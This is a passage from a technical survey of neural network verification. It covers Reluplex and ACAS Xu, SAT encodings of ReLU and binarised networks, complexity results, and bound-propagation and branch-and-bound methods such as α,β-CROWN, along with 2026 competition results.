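Reluplex proved 130 cases, refuted 36 and timed out on five. The 166 answers took about ten days of computing. For the first property, it made about 1.5 million splits across the 41 networks it finished. That is about 37,000 per network, a tiny fraction of 2^300. At the deepest point of each search, it had fixed an average of 47 ReLUs by splitting.

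The counterexample to property 8 exposed a real fault in the network, which disagreed with the table it was meant to reproduce. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining.

The team also tested local robustness around five arbitrary inputs to one network. Around one, Reluplex found a change of at most 0.05 in each input value that altered the advice, and proved that no change of up to 0.025 could. Proofs took much longer for larger regions. Around another input, the time rose from 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01 to about four hours for a radius of 0.1.

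*Global* robustness covers all inputs at once. To check it, Reluplex runs two copies of the network side by side and looks for two nearby inputs whose outputs differ too much. This doubles the number of ReLUs, and the search is no longer limited to the small input region that makes local robustness manageable. Reluplex could check global robustness only on small networks.

### Marabou and splitting the inputs

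Katz and others later built Marabou, a more general framework for verifying networks. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-Driven Clause Learning in Neural Network Verification*, describe the basic loop behind such solvers. The solver first ignores the ReLU rules and solves the linear constraints. If these have no solution, the property holds. If they have a solution that also obeys the ReLU rules, it is a counterexample. Otherwise the solver splits on a ReLU and repeats the process for both phases. Marabou adds stronger methods for tightening bounds, and researchers have applied it to robots, computer networks and aerospace systems.

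A verifier can split the input region instead of the ReLUs. It might halve the range of distances and examine near and far intruders separately. A smaller region tightens the bounds on all 300 ReLUs at once and may fix many of their phases. With five inputs, halving every range produces only 2^5 = 32 boxes. Halving the range of every pixel in a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit would produce 2^784, or about 10^236.

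Even with five inputs, splitting does not always save time. In the robustness test that took Reluplex about four hours (14,560 seconds), a central region half as wide in each input took 1,331 seconds. Covering the full region requires 32 regions of that size, which would take 42,592 seconds if all were equally hard. Input splitting saves time when a quick estimate can settle most of the boxes, so that the verifier needs to divide only the few that remain.

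Splitting the input range into smaller boxes can also fail to finish. Suppose a network computes 1 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is always 1, and the verifier has to prove that the output never exceeds 1. If it bounds the two ReLUs separately, then for x between 3 and 3.1 it takes the first to be as high as 3.1 and the second as low as 3, which gives an upper bound of 1.1. Smaller boxes reduce the excess but never remove it. A solver that keeps track of the equations can cancel the two terms.

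Several of the competition's entrants choose their splits accordingly. Ladner and colleagues report that PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, can split inputs on small networks and switches to splitting ReLUs on larger ones. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, splits both at once.

### Clause learning for networks

When Reluplex undoes a split, it does not learn a clause that would keep it from reaching the same contradiction elsewhere. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, argue that Reluplex gave up much of what makes SAT solvers effective, including clause learning and restarts, by moving the ReLUs into the arithmetic. Their verifier, NeuralSAT, goes back to having the SAT solver choose whether each ReLU is on or off, using a true/false variable for each one. The theory solver combines linear programming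 with quick estimates of the possible outputs, and it sends the SAT solver any on/off settings that the estimates force.

Their example has two inputs, x1 between −1 and 1 and x2 between −2 and 2, and two ReLUs:

- x3 = ReLU(−0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1)
- x4 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- output x5 = −x3 + x4 − 1

The property is that x5 never exceeds 0. NeuralSAT first estimates an upper bound of 1 for x5, which is too loose to prove the property, so it assumes that the ReLU x4 is off. The output is then at most −1, so this case contains no counterexample. NeuralSAT learns the clause "x4 is on", and unit propagation applies it immediately.

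With x4 on, x1 + x2 must be more than 1. This makes x3 at least 0.5, so x3 must be on too. The output is now a plain weighted sum, 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 3, with a maximum of −0.5. No counterexample remains, so NeuralSAT has proved the property with only one decision.

Clause learning and restarts let NeuralSAT verify 53 per cent more problems on a challenging benchmark. Duong and colleagues also found that it significantly outperformed Marabou, which did not learn clauses, and came second to α,β-CROWN on problems from the competition. In 2026 NeuralSAT finished fourth in the competition's regular track, with 2,637 correct answers and 94 incorrect ones.

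Shorter clauses are more useful because they exclude more of the search. The simplest way to learn a clause is to forbid the whole list of decisions that led to a contradiction, but if the list has 40 decisions, the clause excludes only a part of the search the solver has just finished. Shortening the list by trial and error takes time. Isac and colleagues instead derive the clause from a proof of the contradiction.

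Such a proof adds up multiples of the network's equations to obtain one that cannot hold. In their example, the output is y = f2 + 2·f3, the input b3 of the third ReLU equals f1, and the solver is looking for an output of −1 or less. It has assumed that ReLUs 2 and 3 are both off. Combining the two equations gives

b3 − f1 − 2·f2 − 4·f3 + 2y = 0.

But ReLU 3 is off, so b3 is at most 0. The outputs f1, f2 and f3 cannot be negative, and 2y is at most −2. The left side is therefore at most −2 and cannot equal 0. This contradiction doesn't depend on the assumption that ReLU 2 is off, so the learned clause needs to include only ReLU 3.

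A contradiction may have several proofs, and some give better clauses than others. Here the equation for y is enough by itself, because f2 + 2·f3 cannot be negative. That proof uses neither assumption, so it would end the search at once.

Isac and his co-authors connected Marabou to a modern SAT solver and report that their method was two to three times faster than a similar approach. On queries that specify which neurons are on or off, it outperformed even highly optimised verifiers. These gains are useful but don't remove the exponential growth. If each additional ReLU that needs a split doubles the work, a threefold speed-up lets the solver handle fewer than two more in the same time.

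### ACAS Xu in 2026

The competition still includes the ACAS Xu networks. It checks the first four properties on all 45 networks, as the Reluplex researchers did in later work, which adds 15 cases to the 171 from 2017. The time limits for all 186 cases add up to about six hours, whereas Reluplex needed about ten days for the 166 it completed. The hardware is different, so the comparison does not measure the improvement in the algorithms alone.

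Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, who proposed another of the 2026 benchmarks, consider many existing test problems either too easy or too hard to tell modern verifiers apart. Their program, ReluSplitter, makes problems from ACAS Xu and other collections harder. It looks for ReLUs that stay in one phase and rewrites the network so that the verifier can no longer treat them as fixed. The new network computes exactly the same function, so the difficulty of a problem depends partly on how it is written, as with the SAT formulas for geometry problems.

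### What the proofs cover

A proof of property 3 covers every input in its stated region, but that region is only about one 40-millionth the size of the region for property 7, which allows the widest input ranges of the ten properties. Reluplex timed out on property 7, among others.

The third property also requires very little, because it allows any of the four turns. The aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second, so they meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn would change the ownship's heading by less than 3 degrees in that time, so proving the property doesn't show that the turn will prevent a collision.

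Proving that the aircraft won't collide would require modelling how both of them move and how the advice changes over time. The system switches between the 45 networks as the previous advisory and the vertical separation change, while each proof covers a single network at a single moment. Each proof also assumes that the five inputs are correct. If a sensor reports the wrong distance, the network may give advice that suits the reported distance but not the real one. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with earlier work that identified safe regions for a table-based version of ACAS X, to verify that following the networks' advice avoids collisions.

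The properties may be wrong. Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may give "clear of conflict" the worst score even when the intruder is far away. Property 1 covers the same inputs, and Reluplex proved it for at least 31 of those 35 networks. On these networks, "clear of conflict" always scores below the threshold but is sometimes the worst of the five options.

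## Logic formulas written as networks, and binary networks written as formulas

Splitting on a ReLU in a verifier is much like setting a variable to true or false in a SAT solver. A ReLU network can encode a logical formula so that the network has a counterexample exactly when the formula has a solution, which means verification can be as hard as solving the formula. Conversely, a network whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1 can be translated into a formula and given to a SAT solver.

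### From a clause to a ReLU

The network has one input for each variable of the formula, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause "x1 or not x2 or x3" is false only when x1 = 0, x2 = 1 and x3 = 0. For that combination, ReLU(x2 − x1 − x3) outputs 1, and for the other seven it outputs 0. In general, the ReLU for a clause receives 1 minus the number of conditions in the clause that hold, with "not x" counted as 1 − x. The network subtracts the outputs of all these ReLUs from 1. The result, y1, is 1 exactly when every clause is true.

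The trouble is that a network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1. The six-clause formula that Szeider used has no solution, and its clauses become:

1. ReLU(1 − a − b − c)
2. ReLU(c − a − b)
3. ReLU(b − a)
4. ReLU(a − b)
5. ReLU(a + b − c − 1)
6. ReLU(a + b + c − 2)

If a, b and c are all ½, none of the six ReLUs receives a positive number, so y1 is 1 and the formula appears to have a solution. Setting every variable to ½ gives the same output for any formula whose clauses all have at least two conditions, whether or not it has a solution, because each condition counts as ½ and each clause therefore adds up to at least 1.

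A second output, y2, rules out fractional inputs. It adds up the expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the variables. This expression equals x up to ½ and 1 − x beyond it, so on the interval from 0 to 1 it is zero at the two ends and positive in between. A counterexample must have y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0, so it must be a true/false assignment that satisfies every clause.

Suppose a verifier now splits on ReLU(2a − 1). If that ReLU is off, y2 ≤ 0 forces a to be 0. The third ReLU must output 0, so b is also 0. The first ReLU then requires c to be at least 1, while the second requires it to be at most 0, which is a contradiction. If ReLU(2a − 1) is on, a is 1, the fourth ReLU forces b to be 1, and the last two place contradictory constraints on c. The split corresponds to a decision in a SAT solver, and the deductions that follow are unit propagation done with arithmetic.

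The network is hardly bigger than the formula, with one ReLU per clause and at most two per variable. The formula for ten pigeons in nine holes would become a network with 90 inputs and 595 ReLUs. So a verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would also be a fast SAT solver.

### The SAT ReLU benchmark

Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester used this construction to test verifiers for bugs. His SAT ReLU benchmark in the competition consists of 100 random formulas with 2 to 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable. Half are satisfiable, and Manino knows in advance which ones. Each formula becomes a network with a single hidden layer, and the time limit averages about 100 seconds.

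A satisfiable formula is easy to generate by picking an assignment first and then drawing random clauses that it satisfies. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) describe generating unsatisfiable formulas for a related set of 96 problems. They started with the contradiction "x1" and "not x1", then repeatedly replaced a clause with two longer copies, adding, for example, "or x7" to one and "or not x7" to the other. Each replacement leaves the formula unsatisfiable.

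Formulas made this way also have short resolution proofs, because resolution can merge each pair of copies back into the clause they came from. The largest formulas in that set have 864 clauses, so resolution can refute them in at most 863 steps. If Manino generated the competition's formulas in the same way, they too have short resolution proofs, unlike the pigeonhole formula.

Ladner and colleagues report these results for 2026:

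| Tool | Developed at | Unsatisfiable, proved (of 50) | Satisfiable, solved (of 50) | Wrong answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Illinois and others | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Vibecheck | Stony Brook | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| NeuralSAT | George Mason | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Bright | Kent | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| PyRAT | CEA-List | 39 | 50 | 0 | 89 |
| CORA | TU Munich | 50 | 49 | 1 | 84 |
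| ACT | New South Wales | 1 | 50 | 0 | 51 |
| NNV | Vanderbilt | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| n2v | Vanderbilt | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| SobolBox | IIT Gandhinagar | 0 | 49 | 0 | 49 |
| nnenum | Stony Brook | 3 | 28 | 0 | 31 |
| SuperSimple | RWTH Aachen | 31 | 34 | 14 | 0 |
| Agate | independent | 1 | 0 | 42 | 0 |

Ten of the thirteen tools solved at least 49 of the satisfiable formulas, but only five proved all the unsatisfiable ones. SobolBox earned almost half the maximum score without proving any formula unsatisfiable. For problems with binary inputs, it switches to a discrete search that tries rounded samples and improves them at random, and in that mode it never returns "unsatisfiable". SuperSimple got 65 answers right, worth 650 points, and lost 2,100 points for the 14 it got wrong.

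A verifier can get a perfect score here without being a good SAT solver, because the formulas are small. The largest have 100 variables and at most 500 clauses, whereas the Pythagorean triples formula was about 30 times that size even after simplification.

### Repairing the NP-completeness proof

Katz and colleagues published Reluplex in 2017 together with the claim that verification is NP-complete. The claim is correct, but Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found a flaw in each half of the original proof.

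One half shows that verification is at least as hard as SAT, using a construction like the one above. To keep the inputs close to 0 or 1, Katz and his co-authors required ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to be at most ε, for some small ε. Every input from 0 to 1 meets this condition, not only those within ε of 0 or 1 as they claimed. At ½, for example, the expression is 0. The all-½ input is therefore allowed, which can make an unsatisfiable formula look satisfiable. Sälzer and Lange instead use ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at 0 and 1. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)*, from 2026, uses the same expression.

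The other half shows that verification is in NP. Katz and colleagues argued that checking a counterexample takes only one run of the network. But inputs are real numbers, and they had not ruled out that every counterexample might have too many digits to write down. Sälzer and Lange guess the activation pattern instead. Fixing the pattern leaves a linear program, which is solvable in polynomial time. By a standard theorem, a linear program of this kind that has an optimal solution also has one that is short to write down, so a short counterexample exists whenever any counterexample does.

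The repaired proof also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs. If that number stays below some fixed limit, verification takes polynomial time, however many inputs there are. Without such a limit, verification is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. Sälzer and Lange show separately that it remains hard when the weights and biases take only three values (zero, one positive number and one negative number).

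Even a rough estimate of a network's maximum output is hard to compute. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) builds a network that outputs 0 everywhere if the formula is unsatisfiable and reaches 1 somewhere if it is satisfiable. The network gives "x" a positive value only when the input is above ½, and "not x" a positive value only when it is below ½. Any input that gives every clause a positive value can therefore be rounded to a satisfying assignment, so the network needs no second output to exclude fractions. Anyone who could quickly tell whether the network's maximum was nearer to 0 or to 1 could solve SAT quickly.

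### Few inputs, many neurons

All the networks built from formulas so far have one input per variable, so a hard formula needs many inputs. In *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, Ferlez and Shoukry prove that, for two architectures, verification time grows only polynomially with the number of neurons if the number of inputs is fixed.

One of these is the *shallow* network, which has a single hidden layer. When the number of inputs is fixed, it has only polynomially many linear regions. A known algorithm can list them without trying every activation pattern, and the verifier then solves a small set of linear programs for each region.

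The degree of that polynomial is roughly the number of inputs. With five inputs, doubling the number of ReLUs multiplies the number of regions by up to about 32. With 100 inputs, as in the largest SAT ReLU problems, doubling them multiplies the bound by about 2^100, or 10^30. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict NP-completeness, and it is little help for images, which have many inputs.

The other architecture is the *two-level lattice* network, which computes several linear functions, takes the smallest in each of several groups, and outputs the largest of those. It can represent any function that a ReLU network can, but may need exponentially more neurons than a deep network. The problem looks easy for this architecture partly because it has been written out at greater length.

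Ferlez also contributed 32 lattice problems to the competition. The networks have two inputs and up to 67 million parameters, many of them zero. Five tools answered every problem correctly in 2026, but one of them, SobolBox, does not prove its "holds" answers.

Having few inputs does not guarantee that a deep network is easy to search. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) encodes an entire truth assignment as one input number. In base 4, this number has one digit for each variable, which is 1 for true and 3 for false. The network's output has one base-4 digit for each clause, which is 0 if the clause is satisfied. An output of 0 therefore means that the assignment satisfies the whole formula.

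The choice of digits matters because a ReLU's output changes continuously with its input. Four times the input lies between 1 and 2 if the first digit is 1, and between 3 and 4 if it is 3. A few ReLUs can read the digit exactly by switching from one value to the other in the gap between 2 and 3. Subtracting that digit leaves the remaining ones, so the network can read the digits one at a time, layer by layer. In this theorem, the property covers only inputs whose digits are all 1 or 3, not a whole interval.

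### Exact computer arithmetic

The results so far treat the inputs and weights as ideal numbers, but chips often run *quantised* networks, which store values as fixed-width integers. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2021), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, proved that verifying such networks bit for bit is PSPACE-hard when the properties can refer to individual bits. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes NP, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger.

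This matters less in practice. With 8-bit numbers, the problem stays in NP, because a counterexample is a short string of bits that one run of the network can check. Unless NP and PSPACE are equal, the extra difficulty can arise only when the numbers may be exponentially wider than the description of the problem, and no chip uses such numbers. Still, Manino and colleagues mention indications that verifiers for ideal numbers solve a fundamentally easier problem than verifiers for real software, even apart from rounding errors.

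### Worst cases and trained networks

NP-hardness concerns the worst case and doesn't say whether the networks that people train are among the hard ones.

A network built from a formula is close to the worst case for a verifier. Each variable can take any value from 0 to 1, so almost every ReLU can be either on or off. The midpoint, where every variable is 0.5, seems to satisfy every clause, so bounds on y1 alone prove nothing. A property of a trained network often covers a much smaller input region, where many ReLUs never switch.

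*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) argues that verification can stay hard when a network's weights are randomly disturbed, so the hardness does not depend on choosing them precisely. Its construction starts from a theorem by Johan Håstad, which shows that deciding whether a formula is satisfiable is NP-hard even when every assignment to an unsatisfiable formula is guaranteed to violate at least a tenth of the clauses. For a formula with 1,000 clauses, the two cases then differ by at least 100 violated clauses instead of possibly just one. This leaves a wide margin between the corresponding networks, which small random changes to the weights need not erase.

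So the hardness does not depend on the weights being exact. But none of these theorems describes trained networks, since even the noisy networks are copies of hand-built ones. For trained networks we have to rely on experiments, which show that size is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. One problem set in the 2026 competition, on the stability of a small drone's controller, uses a network with just 275 parameters and six inputs. Of the 80 properties, 68 hold. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved all 68, and no other tool proved any. PyRAT, which came third overall, found eight of the 12 violations. The number of parameters clearly doesn't explain these failures, though unsupported features may explain some of them.

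### A binary neuron counts votes

In a *binarised* neural network, the weights and the values passed between layers are +1 or −1. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds the results, and outputs the sign of the total. Such networks need little memory and energy.

A neuron might compute sign(x1 + x2 − x3 + x4 − x5). Each of the five terms is +1 or −1, so their sum is positive exactly when at least three are +1. If we read +1 as true and −1 as false, the neuron outputs +1 when at least three of these conditions hold: x1, x2, not x3, x4, not x5.

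To write this as clauses, note that at least three of the five hold if and only if at most two fail. In other words, any three of them must include one that holds. There are ten ways to choose three out of five:

- x1 or x2 or not x3
- x1 or x2 or x4
- x1 or x2 or not x5
- x1 or not x3 or x4
- x1 or not x3 or not x5
- x1 or x4 or not x5
- x2 or not x3 or x4
- x2 or not x3 or not x5
- x2 or x4 or not x5
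- not x3 or x4 or not x5

These clauses force the neuron to output +1. If its output y feeds into another layer, y must be free to take either value. Adding "or not y" to all ten clauses makes them apply only when y is true. Ten similar clauses cover the case where y is false, and the 20 clauses together describe the neuron exactly. Constants inside the neuron only change the number of votes required. In hidden layers the totals are small integers, so there are no rounding errors.

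Listing the clauses this way quickly becomes impossible. A neuron with 101 inputs and a majority rule would need about 2 × 10^29 clauses to force an output of +1. A practical encoding adds variables that represent a running count, such as "at least 7 of the first 20 conditions hold", and derives each count from the counts one step earlier. This neuron would need about 5,000 new variables and a few clauses for each.

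The translation gives a SAT solver an exact description of the network, but doesn't guarantee that the solver will be fast. A binarised neuron can check whether at least one of a clause's three conditions holds, so binarised networks can represent any formula, and verifying them is NP-complete too. Resolution also handles counting badly, as the pigeonhole formula shows.

### Solving the formulas and counting their solutions

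In *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues gave what they describe as the first exact translation of a deep network into a logical formula. They used SAT solvers to check the robustness of medium-sized networks that classify handwritten digits.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, changed both the solver and the networks. Their solver handles "at least k of n" constraints without expanding them into clauses. They also trained the networks to have many zero weights and low vote thresholds, which makes the formulas simpler. On standard sets of digits and small colour photographs, their system was hundreds to thousands of times faster than exact verification of ordinary networks with the same architecture, and in most cases it proved a comparable share of images robust.

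Writing a network as a formula also makes it possible to count counterexamples. A verifier returns "violated" whether the network fails on one input in a trillion or on half of them. Counting a formula's solutions exactly is at least as hard as solving any problem in NP, so Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks and Its Security Applications*, estimate the number, with a limit on the error that is guaranteed to hold with a chosen probability.

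Estimates of this kind rely on random parity conditions, such as "an even number of x2, x5 and x9 are true". Each condition removes about half of the solutions, and the program keeps adding conditions until few enough solutions remain for a SAT solver to list. If 30 solutions remain after 40 conditions, the original number was about 30 × 2^40, or 3 × 10^13. The method works only if each bad input corresponds to exactly one solution of the formula, so the encoding must ensure that each input determines the values of all the counting variables.

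Random sampling could estimate the same number only if failures were common, whereas the solver can also find very rare ones. Baluta and her co-authors used their method to measure robustness and bias, and to estimate how often an implanted trigger succeeds. The solver must handle both the network's formula and the added parity conditions, so the method has the same limits as SAT solving on large networks.

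### Traffic signs in 2026

The 2026 competition included three binarised networks that recognise German traffic signs, contributed by Mădălina Erașcu and Andreea Postovan of the West University of Timișoara. The networks have between 0.9 and 1.8 million parameters, nearly all of them binary, and classify 96, 95 and 82 per cent of the German test images correctly. For each network, the proposers chose three images at random and asked whether the network's answer stays the same when every pixel may change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15. This gives 45 problems, each with a 480-second time limit.

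No tool proved any of the 45 problems. α,β-CROWN refuted 36, Vibecheck 22 and PyRAT one, so at most nine remain open. Ladner and colleagues list no results for the other tools. At least nine of α,β-CROWN's 36 counterexamples change each pixel by no more than 3, because the three larger radii account for only 27 problems.

Methods that work well on other networks have trouble with the sign function. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so a gradient search has no direction to follow unless it substitutes a smoother function. If a neuron's total could have either sign, a verifier that computes bounds can only place the neuron's output between −1 and +1, which is the function's full range.

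None of the three tools that scored translates the network into a logical formula, so these results don't show how well a SAT solver would have done. The networks are also a harder test than Jia and Rinard's, because Erașcu and Postovan designed theirs for accuracy and did not train them to be easy to verify.

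## Image classifiers: splitting the problem and bounding each part

The tools that scored on the traffic signs compute bounds on a network's outputs. They do much better on ReLU networks, which include most of the competition's image classifiers. When a bound is too loose to prove a property, they split the problem and bound each part, a method called *branch and bound*.

### Local robustness as a formula

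To write local robustness as a formula, let x0 be an image that the network labels correctly, t its label, and f(x, j) the score that the network gives label j for an image x. The network is robust at x0 with radius ε if

f(x, t) − f(x, j) > 0

for every label j other than t and every image x with ‖x − x0‖∞ ≤ ε. The last condition means that no pixel value in x differs from the corresponding value in x0 by more than ε.

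The left side of the inequality is the *margin* over label j. A network with 100 labels has 99 margins, and the verifier must show that all of them stay above zero. A positive lower bound on each margin is enough, so the verifier doesn't have to find its exact minimum.

### Intervals and triangles

An example with one input shows how the methods differ:

y = 0.2 + ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x), for x from −1 to 1

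Suppose y is a margin, so the verifier must prove it is always positive. When x is negative, both ReLUs output 0 and y is 0.2. When x is positive, y is 0.2 + x, so the true minimum is 0.2.

*Interval bounds* record only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. The first ReLU outputs between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the lowest y these ranges allow is 0.2 + 0 − 1 = −0.8. No x gives this value, because the first ReLU outputs 0 only if x is at most 0, and the second outputs 1 only if x is 1. Interval bounds don't capture this dependence between the two outputs, and in a deep network the resulting error tends to grow from layer to layer.

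The *triangle relaxation* keeps track of how each ReLU's output depends on its input. If the input b can be anywhere from l to u, with l negative and u positive, the output f satisfies three inequalities:

- f ≥ 0
- f ≥ b
- f ≤ u(b − l)/(u − l)

The third inequality keeps f on or below the straight line that joins the ReLU's values at l and u. On a graph of f against b, the three inequalities enclose a triangle. The ReLU runs along the two lower edges, so the relaxation includes every point on the ReLU's graph between l and u, but it also includes the rest of the triangle.

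In the example, the second ReLU outputs at most (x + 1)/2, and the first outputs at least 0 and at least 2x. So y is at least 0.2 + max(0, 2x) − (x + 1)/2. This expression is lowest at x = 0, where it equals −0.3. The relaxation allows the second ReLU to output 0.5 at that point, although its real output is 0.

The verifier now has a suspected counterexample, x = 0. Running the network on it gives 0.2, which satisfies the property. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) call this a false alarm in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*.

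### Working backwards from the output

Finding the lowest value that all the triangles together allow is a linear program, and for a large image classifier it is slow to solve. CROWN, the method on which α,β-CROWN builds, uses only two straight lines for each ReLU, one below it and one above. It then works backwards from the output:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the outputs of the last ReLU layer.
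2. Replace each output that has a positive weight by its lower line, and each that has a negative weight by its upper line. This can only lower the sum.
3. The sum now depends on the inputs of those ReLUs, which are weighted sums of the outputs of the layer before. Substitute these and collect the terms.
4. Repeat until only the pixels remain, then set each pixel to its lowest or highest permitted value, depending on the sign of its weight.

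The calculation goes all the way back to the pixels, so terms that involve the same pixel can cancel, which cannot happen with intervals. The lines depend on l and u, so the verifier must first bound the input of every ReLU. It can use the same procedure for this, starting from that ReLU instead of the output.

The upper line is the top edge of the triangle. The lower line can be f = αb for any slope α between 0 and 1. In the example, this gives

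y ≥ 0.2 + 2αx − (x + 1)/2 = −0.3 + (2α − 0.5)x.

For x between −1 and 1, the minimum of the right side is −0.3 − |2α − 0.5|. A slope of 0 gives a bound of −0.8, which is no better than interval bounds, and a slope of 1 gives −1.8. The best slope is ¼, which gives −0.3. This matches the bound from the triangle relaxation without requiring a linear program to be solved.

α-CROWN finds good slopes by gradient ascent. It computes how the bound changes with each α, moves all the slopes a little in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop at any point without risking a false proof. According to the developers' description in Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN optimises the bounds on the hidden layers together with those on the output.

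PyRAT and CORA use *zonotopes*, which carry dependencies forwards through the network instead. Every quantity is a weighted sum of shared error terms, so two ReLUs that depend on the same pixel can still partly cancel. The basic form bounds each ReLU between two parallel lines. In the example, these lines have a slope of ½, and the bound is again −0.8.

### Splitting, and keeping track of the split

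No choice of slope raises the lower bound above −0.3, so the verifier has to split the problem. If it splits on the sign of x, both ReLUs are off in one half, where y is 0.2, and both are on in the other, where y is 0.2 + x. The lower bound is 0.2 in each half, which proves the property.

Verifiers usually split on ReLUs for image classifiers, because an image has too many pixels to split their ranges, as the ACAS Xu section explained. Assuming that a ReLU is off restricts its input, but the backward calculation still covers every image in the original set, including those that turn the ReLU on.

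In the branch where the first ReLU in the example is off, y = 0.2 − ReLU(x). The upper line for the second ReLU then gives a lower bound of −0.3 − x/2. Over the range from −1 to 1, this bound is lowest at x = 1, where it is −0.8. That is worse than the bound before the split, and x = 1 isn't possible when the first ReLU is off.

β-CROWN corrects this by adding β·2x to the bound, where β is zero or positive. The first ReLU is off only if 2x is at most 0, so within this case the extra term can only lower the expression and the bound stays valid. With β = ¼ the terms in x cancel, leaving −0.3. For a ReLU that the verifier assumes to be on, it subtracts the term instead. The verifier optimises all the β values by gradient ascent together with the slopes.

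The bound is still −0.3 because the verifier is using an outdated range for the second ReLU. Recomputing that range from x ≤ 0 shows that the second ReLU is off too, and the bound rises to 0.2. In a large network, recomputing every range after every split would take a lot of computation. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an addition to α,β-CROWN called Clip-and-Verify, which tightens such ranges and removes parts of the problem that cannot contain a counterexample. Its developers report that it more than halved problem size and running time when they verified the stability of neural controllers.

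The choice of ReLU also matters. If the verifier had split on the second one, it could have kept all the old ranges. With that ReLU off, a slope of 0 for the first gives a bound of 0.2. With it on, the bound is 0.2 + (2α − 1)x, and a slope of ½ gives 0.2. Verifiers therefore estimate in advance which split is likely to improve the bound most.

Once the verifier has fixed every undecided ReLU, the best values of β give the exact minimum in each part, so the method is complete in exact arithmetic.

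### Which part to examine first

Zhang and colleagues illustrate branch and bound on a small network with two inputs between 0 and 1, whose output must be at least −2.5. They add 2.5 to the output, so that a negative bound means the property is still unproved. The first bound is −2.1, a false alarm. Splitting on a ReLU gives two parts with bounds of −2 and −1.8, also false alarms. The verifier splits each part again, giving four. It proves the property for two of them, gets a false alarm in the third, and finds a real counterexample in the fourth, where the bound is −1.4.

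Standard branch and bound handles the parts in the order it creates them. Oliva, a program by Zhang and colleagues, starts with the parts it ranks as most likely to contain a counterexample, based on how negative the bound is and how often the verifier has already split the part. In the example, Oliva splits the part with the bound of −2 first, finds the counterexample there and doesn't need to split the other. Across 690 problems, it was up to 25 times faster than existing methods on handwritten digits and up to 80 times faster on small colour photographs.

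Most of this advantage comes from properties that are false. When a property holds, the verifier has to check every part, so a better order saves almost nothing.

### Cutting planes and integer variables

A *cutting plane* is an extra inequality that every real input satisfies but some points of the relaxation violate. In the example, ReLU(2x) is always twice ReLU(x), so the verifier can add the inequality f1 ≥ 2·f2, where f1 is the output of ReLU(2x) and f2 is the output of ReLU(x). This rules out the false alarm, which had f1 = 0 and f2 = 0.5. It also gives y = 0.2 + f1 − f2 ≥ 0.2 + f2 ≥ 0.2, so the property follows without any split.

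In a real network, the verifier has to find such inequalities itself. α,β-CROWN has two components that do this, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS. BICCOS derives cuts from branch and bound. Suppose the verifier has proved that no counterexample has ReLU 3 on and ReLU 8 off. If z3 and z8 are 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", any counterexample must satisfy z3 ≤ z8. A SAT solver would record the same fact as the clause "not z3 or z8". The inequality can also tighten the bounds in parts of the problem where neither ReLU has been fixed.

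Variables like z3 come from the *mixed-integer* formulation, which describes a ReLU exactly. It keeps f ≥ 0 and f ≥ b from the triangle, and replaces the upper line with two conditions:

- f ≤ u·z
- f ≤ b − l(1 − z)

These constraints force f to equal b when z is 1, and force f to be 0 and b to be at most 0 when z is 0. If z can also be fractional, the result is the triangle relaxation again. The false alarm in the example corresponds to z = ½ for the second ReLU.

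This formulation lets a verifier pass the whole problem to an optimiser such as Gurobi, which has its own methods for splitting and cutting. Tighter bounds l and u help the optimiser because they bring the relaxation closer to the real ReLU and leave fewer ReLUs that need a z. α,β-CROWN first computes these bounds by bound propagation, and uses the mixed-integer formulation only on smaller networks.

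### Undecided ReLUs and graphics processors

The amount of computation depends mainly on how many ReLUs are undecided, meaning their input can be positive or negative within the set. Each undecided ReLU can add an error of up to −ul/(u − l) times its weight in the output, which was 0.5 for the second ReLU in the example. Each one that needs a split can double the number of parts.

A larger radius widens the range of every ReLU's input, so more of these ranges include zero. Bounding those ReLUs adds error, which widens the ranges in the next layer too. A verifier may therefore prove a property in a second at one radius but fail to finish at a slightly larger one.

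Graphics processors have made much larger searches practical. Bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which these chips already handled in neural network training. The parts of a split problem share the same weights and differ only in whether a few neurons are assumed to be on or off, so a graphics processor can bound a large batch of them at once. The usual methods for solving linear programs are much harder to speed up this way because they take many steps, each depending on earlier ones.

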